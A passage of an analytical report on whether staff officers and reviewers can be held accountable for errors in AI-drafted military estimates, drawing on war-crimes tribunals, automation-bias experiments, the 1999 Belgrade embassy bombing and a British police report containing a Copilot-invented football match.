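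### Staff officers before the postwar tribunals

The tribunals that tried German and Japanese officers after the Second World War had to decide how far a staff officer is guilty of crimes that a commander ordered. Their judgments are still the fullest treatment of the question, though they are old and concern mass murder, which is very different from a missed planning factor.

In the High Command case, which American judges at Nuremberg decided in October 1948, the defendants included staff officers who argued that they had only drafted what their superiors wanted. The tribunal answered that ideas take effect in an army only once someone turns them into orders, which made staff officers "an indispensable link in the chain of their final execution." It held that an officer commits a crime by putting a criminal idea into the form of a military order, or by personally ensuring that such an order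 reaches the units. The tribunal sentenced Walter Warlimont, a senior planner at Hitler's headquarters, to life imprisonment. He had worked on orders to kill captured Soviet political officers and Allied commandos. Rudolf Lehmann, the head of the high command's legal department, received seven years, largely for drafting.

The tribunal also held that because a chief of staff does not command, he is not guilty of crimes committed within the command merely by holding the post. To be guilty, he must have taken part in the criminal orders or in carrying them out.

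Judges had applied a similar limit eight months earlier in the Hostages case, which concerned German reprisal killings in the Balkans. They convicted most of the commanders but acquitted two chiefs of staff, Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner. Foertsch knew about the killings, but the judges held that "mere knowledge" was not enough to convict him without proof that he had ordered the crime, abetted it or taken a consenting part in it. They noted that he had no authority to command troops and had tried to have some of the unlawful orders withdrawn or softened.

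The two judgments are hard to reconcile. Unlawful orders passed through Foertsch's headquarters, and the High Command tribunal might have examined his role in passing them on more closely. His attempts to soften the orders probably helped him, which suggests that a staff officer's recorded objection can matter to a court as well as to a commander.

The Tokyo tribunal, which tried Japan's leaders, judged Muto Akira differently for his conduct in two staff posts. He was a staff officer under General Matsui Iwane in 1937, when Japanese troops committed mass killings and rapes in Nanking. The tribunal held him not responsible because he was too junior to stop them. In October 1944 he became chief of staff to General Yamashita Tomoyuki in the Philippines, where Japanese troops massacred civilians and starved prisoners. The tribunal found that he was able to influence policy in this post, dismissed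 his claim to have known nothing as "wholly incredible", and convicted him. It also convicted him of other crimes, including some in Sumatra, where he had held command himself, and he was hanged in December 1948.

The Tokyo judges spent only a few sentences on the Philippines and did not identify any order that Muto had drafted. They relied on his influence and on what he must have known, whereas the Nuremberg judges wanted evidence of a personal contribution. Under the Tokyo reasoning, a chief of staff would therefore be at greater risk of conviction than a captain, even if the captain wrote the whole document.

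An officer who knowingly drafts a criminal order would still be guilty if he used a language model to write it. The High Command tribunal held officers guilty whether they wrote such an order themselves or had subordinates do it. A planner who tells a model to write an order for shooting prisoners, and sends out the result, has also turned a criminal idea into a military order.

Suppose instead that a model lists a hospital as a barracks and the planner carelessly forwards the list without reading it. The planner has contributed to the attack, and may have some influence over it, but doesn't know that the target is a hospital and so hasn't put a criminal idea into an order. The likely consequences are those that followed Kunduz, and a planner in the American forces could also be charged with dereliction.

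A harder case is a machine-drafted order that any reader would recognize as criminal, such as an order for a battalion to take no prisoners. An officer who forwarded it unread would not have known what it said, but would have to persuade a court of that. The judges who tried Muto, a chief of staff, did not believe him when he claimed not to know what his own army was doing.

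## Can an accountable reviewer catch the errors in a machine draft?

An accountable officer can catch many of the errors in a machine draft but will seldom have time to catch them all. Experiments suggest that people are least likely to accept a machine's mistakes when they know the work and have formed their own answer first. Holding them accountable helps mainly when they know beforehand that someone competent will question them. In one experiment, telling students to verify the output had no measurable benefit. Most experiments, though, asked people to accept or reject a single piece of advice, which is easier than noticing that several pages of text leave out a truck-availability rate.

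### The arithmetic of a review

Suppose a model drafts a logistics estimate with 200 checkable statements, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. These numbers and the reviewers' success rates below are invented. The draft contains two errors on average, and without review, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one reaches the commander.

A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors lowers that chance to 33 percent. For an error to get through, a statement has to be wrong (1 percent) and the reviewer has to miss it (20 percent), which happens 0.2 percent of the time. The chance that all 200 statements come out right is 0.998 multiplied by itself 200 times, or 67 percent. For a draft of n statements, each wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who catches a share c of the errors:

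chance that at least one error remains = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − c))^n

| Review | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 87% |
| One hour, 20 statements checked perfectly | 1.8 | 84% |
| Catches 30 percent | 1.4 | 75% |
| Catches 80 percent | 0.4 | 33% |
| Two reviewers, each catching 80 percent independently | 0.08 | 8% |
| Two reviewers, the second trusting the first | 0.4 | 33% |

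At three minutes a statement, checking a 200-statement draft takes ten hours, which would use up most of a division staff's planning time before an attack. An officer with one hour can check 20 statements. Even if that officer makes no mistakes, the other 180 go forward unchecked, so the review hardly changes the odds that an error gets through. An experienced G-4 would do better by starting with the lines on which the commander's decision depends, such as fuel on hand and daily lift. The formula doesn't reflect this advantage because it counts a misspelled depot and a missing 75,000 gallons as one error each.

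The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently, every error is equally easy to catch, two reviewers' misses are unrelated, and reviewers never add errors of their own. None of these assumptions will hold fully in practice. One wrong assumption about the trucks makes every figure that depends on it wrong, so errors come in clusters. Two logistics officers who learned from the same guide will tend to overlook the same things, so 8 percent is a best case.

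The larger problem is that the formula covers only the statements in the draft. The models in Scale AI's test of mission-analysis briefs failed mostly by leaving things out. A reviewer could confirm all 200 statements in the fuel estimate and still approve it with the availability rate missing.

### How often people follow a machine's mistakes

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine failed to flag. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, an older report to NASA. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit, and half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were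 always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. This is only a correlation, but it should concern a headquarters that expects the captain to remain responsible.

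The best evidence on future officers is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age, from nine countries, who had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

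Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public had an 18.2 percent chance, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI.

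Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap between the cadets and the public to the cadets' education and AI training. They may be right, though a cadet's measured background in AI did not predict these errors. The public sample also did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets, and scored 52 percent in practice rounds, barely better than chance, compared with the cadets' 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. However, the gap persisted after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

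The public data came from a larger experiment on 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. Kahn and colleagues write that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. If that holds for staffs, the officers most prone to automation bias may be those who have used a chatbot for a month and found it reliable.

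The cadets' results depend on every participant having given an answer before seeing the advice. A headquarters may not reproduce that condition, because a captain who opens a finished fuel estimate sees the machine's answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that audit software, summarizes earlier research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before they see its recommendation.

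Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 percent). Relying more on a tested adviser is reasonable if the claim of testing is true, but a captain could easily take the Pentagon's approval of GenAI.mil as a sign that someone has tested it on fuel estimates.

### Experts and deadlines

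Many laboratory studies recruit people who neither know the task nor care about it, which probably exaggerates automation bias for experienced officers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, while all four of the others used experts on tasks that fit their work. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find automation bias among experts doing their own kind of task.

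Wrong suggestions from software can mislead experts too, and have made radiologists of every experience level read mammograms less accurately. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, their estimates crossed a 25 percent threshold to the AI's side. These changes did slightly more harm than good, correcting 29 mistakes but overturning 38 correct judgments.

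Time pressure did not make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often; the rate stayed at about 7 percent. But their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. The experimenters had too little usable data for a formal test, so this is a hint at most. If it carried over to a G-4 section, a deadline would make the bad fuel figures worse without making them more frequent.

Better models could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose, in the review arithmetic, that a new model gets only one statement in 1,000 wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 30 percent of errors instead of 80. The chance that an error remains still falls from 33 to 13 percent, so in this invented case the commander is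 better off with the better model and the less careful reviewer. But the reviewer has also lost practice, and would do badly if an unfamiliar kind of operation pushed the model's error rate back up.

### Text compared with advice

None of the experiments described so far tested drafting. A student with a gauge or a cadet with an aircraft picture gets one recommendation, which is either right or wrong. Most earlier studies of over-reliance had this form, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). But a fuel estimate can be partly right. Most of its sentences may be accurate while its conclusion is too confident, or it may give a correct figure for the wrong day.

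A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues is closer to staff work. They recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to go wrong. The consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes and write a recommendation. Those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. The experiment shows that professionals doing their own kind of work can be more likely to hand in a wrong recommendation when they use a model, though a newer model might well solve that particular problem.

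A model can also change what the drafter believes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions afterwards shifted toward the views it suggested. A captain may therefore sincerely describe an estimate as "my honest assessment" even though it repeats the model's view.

*Trusting the Tool* summarizes research which found that people who get fluent help from language models feel they understand the subject well but learn the least. An officer who feels this way could sincerely pass Lerch's test of staking a reputation on the paper.

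Telling readers that a machine wrote a text changes how they treat it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that the stated source of scientific writing affected how many edits experts made. It also describes experiments with German theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written to identical texts labeled as AI-generated. A "Prepared with GenAI" label would therefore probably change how a G-4 reads an estimate. But the G-4 might not find more errors, because a reader can make many edits to a page and still miss a false number.

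### Telling people to check

In a second cockpit experiment, Skitka tested an instruction much like the Marine Corps' verification rule on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. One group was told it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another was told it had to. The third group was taught about errors of omission and commission, how to avoid them, and the duty to check. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

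The order to verify did not significantly reduce errors. Students who had to check followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who could check but didn't have to. The "Verify" prompt made no difference either. Students who had heard about the errors followed 2.59, a real improvement but still more than two in five. No measure reduced the number of unannounced events students missed.

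Skitka divided the participants among so many conditions that each group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the order. Students in a simulator also have less at stake than a captain whose chief of staff will remember the mistake. Even so, the result is a poor sign for rules that require verification without naming the error to look for. Similarly, in an experiment with an AI decision-support dashboard, people who were told about possible system errors checked more intensively, while people who were reminded of their responsibility did not.

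Adding a second crew member didn't help either, since Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone. The co-pilots were supposed to watch the instruments too, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, much as a chief of staff has other sections' estimates to read. The result is close to the last row of the arithmetic table, where a second reviewer adds nothing. A second reader of the fuel estimate would need time and a separate way to reach the answer, such as starting from the brigades' reports before opening the draft.

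### What accountability changes

Holding people accountable for being right has worked better than telling them to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat-identification task in which 52 students used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the 60 percent aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students the experimenters held accountable.

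Professional pilots responded differently from the students. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them with airline-style automation failures, imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps the imposed accountability added nothing because professionals already expect to answer for their flying. Or perhaps careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible, in which case the feeling isn't what reduces errors. Staff officers already answer to a chief of staff, so they probably resemble the pilots more than the students, and another memorandum reminding them that they are accountable may not change much.

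The timing and audience of accountability also matter. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large literature on when answering to others improves judgment, worsens it or has no effect. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that people think more self-critically if they know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. He said it also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, but that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

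People who are held accountable only after committing to a position tend to defend it. A captain who learns at the outset that the G-4 will ask about the trucks has a reason to look for weak points in the estimate. If the first hard question comes after the estimate has gone to the chief of staff, the captain has a reason to defend the figure of 300,000 gallons. A machine draft may lead the captain to commit earlier, because it presents a conclusion that the captain can accept on first reading, before doing any analysis.

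When people know the views of those they answer to, they drift toward those views. Tetlock's example was politicians, but *Do the Right Thing* found something similar among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasize what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. A G-4 who knows that the commander wants to attack on Thursday might examine a draft finding of "fuel is short" much harder than one of "fuel supports the attack." Making the G-4 more accountable to that commander could make this bias worse.

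### Judging the work or the result

A chief of staff can hold the captain accountable for how the estimate was made (process) or for whether it proved right (outcome). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on evaluating employees, reviews experiments that emphasize the benefits of judging the process, but also notes blind spots in that research.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested accountability for accuracy and for process over ten months. They assigned 1,850 volunteers to forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Some forecasters received scores for accuracy, some for process, and some for both. The process scores depended partly on other forecasters' ratings of their reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect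 forecasts to 2 for confident forecasts that are always wrong. Always saying 50 percent on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

The combined forecasts of the group judged on outcomes scored 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but it was poorly matched with the others and received no feedback, so the lack of accountability may not fully explain its worse score. The process group's written reasoning did more to improve other people's forecasts, which a staff also needs because it writes estimates for others to use.

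The result does not transfer easily to a G-4 section. Chang and colleagues gave forecasters in the outcome group a new accuracy score about three times a month. A division may fight only one large battle in a year of exercises, and how long its fuel lasts depends partly on the enemy. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, discusses the same difficulty for intelligence analysts. A sound forecast can look wrong because policy makers acted on it, and blaming analysts for events outside their control encourages them to follow one another's judgments. Similarly, if a commander halts an attack because the estimate predicts a fuel shortage, nobody learns whether the fuel would have run out.

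Tetlock and Mellers also report the opposing worry, that process checks turn into ritual and that reviewers miss errors in drafts because they all think alike or fear a superior. The process scores in the forecasting tournament were open to the first problem, because half of each score came from measures of activity such as the number of updates, links and clicks on news stories. These measures had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, and Chang and colleagues did not tell the forecasters exactly which ones they used. If officers learned that their headquarters counted clicks on source documents, they would presumably click more.

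A chief of staff could still judge the accuracy of part of the fuel estimate before the battle, because it takes only minutes to check whether the draft used the current fuel reports and the right planning factor.

### Signatures and oaths

The best-known claim about signatures gives reason to be cautious about such claims. In 2012, researchers reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form rather than the bottom. Two laboratory experiments involved 101 and 60 people, and a third experiment used mileage reports from 13,488 car-insurance customers. Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

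Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a group that included all five of the original researchers, could not reproduce the effect in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. Signing first made no difference across six studies with 5,794 people, one of which closely repeated the first laboratory experiment with twelve times as many people. They also noticed an odd difference in the insurance data, where customers in one group had driven about 15,000 miles more on average than those in the other before the experiment began. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data.

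Kristal and colleagues found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing at all in two of their experiments, but considered this too little evidence to conclude that signatures are useless. The wording of a promise may matter more than its position. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing an online tax game with real money. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no significant benefit.

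These experiments all concern lying for money, but a captain who forwards an unread estimate is more often careless than dishonest. A specific statement that the captain has compared the fuel figures with the brigades' reports might do more than an oath of honesty, because the captain could not honestly sign it without opening the reports. The tax game did not test whether such a statement would make anyone open the reports.

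### Errors that reviewers add

Reviewers also overrule correct work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so about two-thirds of overrides replaced a right answer. If the AI was usually right, part of this imbalance arose because there was more correct advice to override. Richer displays of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

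The cadets resisted wrong advice well but were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Cadets failed to follow a correct AI in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer. As a real-world example, they cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

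A small tendency to overcorrect can cancel the benefit of a review, because nearly everything in a good draft is right. In the invented estimate, two of the 200 statements are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors removes 1.6 on average. If the same reviewer wrongly changes one in 100 of the correct statements, that adds almost two new errors, so the reviewed draft has slightly more errors than the original.

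Suppose the model does apply the availability rate and writes that the truck company can lift 225,000 gallons a day. A hurried major multiplies the number of trucks by the size of their trailers, forgets the availability rate, and changes the figure to 300,000. The major has reviewed the draft and taken responsibility for the change, but has introduced an error. A reviewer who checks the planning guide before changing a number is much less likely to do this, so checking against a source helps preserve correct figures as well as find wrong ones.

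The machine's help may also be worth having despite the errors it causes. Skitka's students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than those without it, but they responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 of 100, compared with 83.68). A fair test would likewise compare a checked machine draft with what the captain would have written in the same time.

### Machines that help with the checking

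Software can make a short review more effective. Suppose a second program compares the draft with its sources and flags 80 percent of the wrong statements, along with 10 percent of the right ones. It would flag about 21 of the 200 statements, which an officer could check in a little over an hour. If the officer judged all of those correctly, the chance that an error remained would be 33 percent, compared with 84 percent if the officer spent an hour checking 20 statements chosen at random. These figures are invented too, and they depend on the program finding errors that the drafting model made. A program built on the same model might miss the same errors.

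A checking program can also rely too much on its own tools. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model that looks for security flaws in software gives too much weight to a clean result from a conventional code scanner. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a checking model that passes a fuel figure because it appears in the logistics database, although the figure is marked unconfirmed in the brigade's report.

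Software can also show users why its own advice might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a system did this whenever users' trust was high, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and made final decisions 8 to 20 percent more accurate. The benefit shrank when the counterarguments appeared every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A standard warning at the foot of every machine draft would presumably become less effective too.

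*Trusting the Tool* summarizes research finding that ordinary explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task oneself. A link from "200,000 gallons on hand" to the line in the brigade's report makes the figure easy to check. A paragraph on why the fuel should last gives the captain more to read and may be persuasive even if it is wrong.

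### What remains untested on real staffs

In the experiments above, students read gauges, cadets looked at aircraft pictures and pathologists examined tissue samples. Section chiefs at Fort Polk did review real machine drafts, but the drafts had no planted errors, so the chiefs' catch rate is unknown. Participants in the accountability experiments also answered only for gauge readings, target identifications and forecasts, not for several pages that a language model had written and someone else would edit.

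A staff college could fairly easily measure the missing catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find. Instructors would plant known errors in a machine-drafted estimate, including a wrong figure, an unconfirmed report stated as fact and a missing planning factor. Several G-4 sections would review it under a normal deadline, while others reviewed an estimate written by a captain, with the same errors. Some officers would know from the start that they had to brief the estimate from memory, and others would only have to initial it. The instructors would then count the errors found, the time spent and the correct statements that reviewers made wrong.

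Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with noncommissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers, and they suggest testing teams as well. Teams matter because an estimate passes through a captain, a G-4 and a chief of staff, and each may assume that another has checked the trucks. The tests would also need to last longer. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and Skitka's students flew for little more than an hour, but a staff officer may read accurate drafts for weeks before receiving a wrong one.

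## When does staff review become a signature in name only?

Nobody has measured how often military estimates receive only a nominal review, but scholars and investigators have documented several cases where officials signed or approved work that a proper check would have stopped. The reviewers had often checked something other than the part that was wrong, which some had no way to check.

### More requirements than days

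*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how American officers come to sign for things they have not done. Wong and Gerras, former Army officers who worked at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many officers first insisted that they had never made a false report. After about 20 minutes they would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box," and then gave examples more easily.

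The officers were short of time. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available training days. Ten years later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks before deploying. Commanders could seldom admit this. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would look like a failure beside all the others who reported 100.

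Officers therefore chose which tasks to do and reported the rest as done. One captain recalled that squads would pick their smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, once for each member. Army rules require a superior to counsel each officer at the start of a rating period and every quarter thereafter. Three people sign or initial a form to confirm it. Wong and Gerras found that the quarterly sessions rarely take place, and that officers make up dates for them, taking care to avoid weekends. The second and third signatures add no protection because all three people know that the form has to be complete.

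The people who received the reports also knew that some were inaccurate. When asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, one Pentagon staff officer replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." But a reader who discounts every report cannot tell which ones are honest.

Wong and Gerras argue that repetition makes officers "ethically numb." The first false signature may trouble an officer, but after enough of them, signing becomes a way to get paperwork through. Distance also makes false reporting easier, since most officers would hate to tell a superior face to face that their unit had finished training it had skipped, but they mind less when they only have to check a box. An officer who approves a machine draft by clicking a button is in much the same position.

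Many officers told Wong and Gerras that they were strict about reports that mattered, such as a call to evacuate casualties or an answer to their own commander. One said that a report "going into a staff" might be a little inaccurate if it would not drive a critical decision. But the person filling in the report cannot know how a staff will later use it. Another captain had reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that all of them would break down if ordered to move. The captain saw the number only as a way to fill a box on a slide. A G-4 section, or a language model summarizing unit reports, could take the same number as the truck-availability rate for an attack.

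Wong and Gerras did not count how many officers had signed falsely or how often, so their evidence shows that the practice is familiar across ranks and posts but not how common it is. Most of their examples concern compliance paperwork. An officer who signs for a class that never took place may still check a fuel estimate carefully, because a commander will act on it. However, a rule that officers must verify all AI output is itself a compliance requirement, and it gives them no extra time to do the checking.

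A War on the Rocks commentary, also titled *Lying to Ourselves*, called the study "devastating." Allen, a retired colonel at the same college, wrote in his reply, *Army's paradox*, that he expected the study to stir discussion throughout the Army. A naval forum reprinted Wong and Gerras in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* and noted that the problem was not limited to one service. The Army did not suppress the criticism, and its Center for Army Leadership distributed a video of the lecture. But the problem has lasted for decades. War College researchers had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970.

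### Three meetings about the wrong building

Reviewers can also fail without anyone lying. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and wounding 20. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 meters away. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

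The CIA had the target agency's street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted three maps, none of which showed the agency's building or the embassy's current site. The officer then located the wrong building using land-navigation methods that the American military teaches for locating distant objects. These methods give only an approximate location and are unsuitable for aiming bombs.

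Nobody at the CIA's three review meetings asked how the officer had found the proposed target. The file went forward without a warning that the location was uncertain. Reviewers at the American military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff in Washington assumed the location was accurate.

Two further checks appeared to confirm the location. Reviewers compared the coordinates in the file with those in a database, but an analyst had entered the same mistaken location there, so the two were bound to match. They also searched for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby. All the databases they used still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Some American officials knew about the move because they had visited the new building, but nobody consulted them.

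In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Hamre (1999) testified that the senior officials who approved the target considered whether it was legitimate, what destroying it would achieve, and how to limit other damage. They did not normally question where a target was, so their review was substantive on several points but nominal on the location. Hamre believed that senior officers would have objected if the file had stated how the target was located. A G-4 who examines a fuel estimate's assumptions about the enemy but takes the 300,000 gallons as given does the same kind of partial review.

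One officer outside the process had doubts. He had heard of the target by chance and remembered that the supply agency was a block away. On May 4 he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his view, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he called again on May 7, the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Naples understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the agency. By the CIA's account, he never suspected that it was an embassy, and no senior manager who could have intervened heard about the problem.

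In April 2000, the CIA fired one mid-level employee and gave six others, including a senior officer and four managers, warnings or letters of reprimand that barred them from raises and promotions for a year (Swan, 2000, *CIA-Embassy*). It commended the officer who had raised the doubts (Dejevsky, 2000, *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*). Tenet had told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence failure, but he declined to resign.

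Some of those disciplined thought that the CIA had punished the wrong people. A lawyer for one of them called his client a scapegoat for a faulty system. The Associated Press's *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001) describes a lawsuit in which a CIA operative claimed that his boss could have prevented the attack by asking people who knew Belgrade. The CIA's own records give some support to the complaint about the system. According to its *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the board deciding on penalties still had to ask in October 1999 what the normal process for reviewing such work was. Tenet had already testified that the CIA had no written procedures for officers who worked on targets, which makes it hard to say exactly which check a reviewer skipped.

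### A football match that never took place

The best-documented failure to review AI-generated text comes from a British police force. The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham in November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the local Safety Advisory Group, a council-led body that advises on safety at sports grounds, to keep Maccabi's supporters out. The group agreed on October 16. After heavy public criticism, its chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing, and the group planned to reconsider the decision on October 24.

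The written report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on November 9, 2023, that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination." Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reported this in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary setting out his preliminary findings.

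Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. A staff member researched the fixture, the operation's silver commander (the officer in charge of its tactical plan) prepared the report, and the "most senior level of the force" approved it. But some of the material never went through the force's intelligence section, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation did not help prepare the report. The reviewers therefore did not include the people best placed to ask where the West Ham match came from.

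The false match did not cause the original ban, because the police first presented it to the group eight days after the ban. But Copilot may have had an earlier influence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, cites confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee concluded that the police had failed to do "even basic due diligence."

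Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the report and traced only one of them, about the West Ham match, to AI. The report said Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200. The report also blamed Maccabi supporters for throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch, only one person went into the water. He was a Maccabi supporter, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

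Cooke attributed this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The invented match also seemed to add to the record of a club that the police already considered dangerous. The timing probably made things worse, because the police wrote the report after they had recommended the ban and the public had attacked it, so they already had a position to defend. No one could check the original record of what the Dutch police had said, because the officer who spoke to them had thrown away his handwritten notes after typing them up.

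The force's explanation of the mistake was also wrong. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament, "We do not use AI," in a hearing quoted by PC Gamer. He blamed a Google search, and he repeated the denial to the inspectors and again in Parliament on January 6, 2026. About a week later he apologized. In a letter quoted in Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*, he wrote that he had "understood and been advised" that the match came from a Google search, and that he had honestly believed it. If so, he vouched for the explanation as others had vouched for the report, by relying on what a subordinate told him.

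Guildford stepped down after Cooke's findings and left with almost £60,000, according to Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*. The force suspended its use of Copilot, as recorded in the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford and four others. Its allegations follow the report up the hierarchy:

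- The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.
- A senior officer who led the compiling allegedly failed to make sure that the report was accurate.
- Another senior officer is under investigation for oversight of the document and for a lack of balance.
- Guildford may have failed to ensure that such an influential document received proper scrutiny.

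The last of the five, also a senior officer, faces allegations about the wider operation. The IOPC considered that the staff member, the compiler and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct, but had made no findings. Notices of this kind do not always lead to disciplinary proceedings.

This was a police case, so it doesn't show how a court-martial or an American general would treat the people involved. The Safety Advisory Group was also not a commander and did not direct the officers who wrote for it. But the document was produced much like staff work. A researcher found a fact, a more senior officer put it into a report, someone above approved it, and the people who had to decide could not see the source. A false sentence about fuel could reach a division commander the same way. In both settings, a reviewer who looks only for AI mistakes would miss human ones.

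### What is known about Minab

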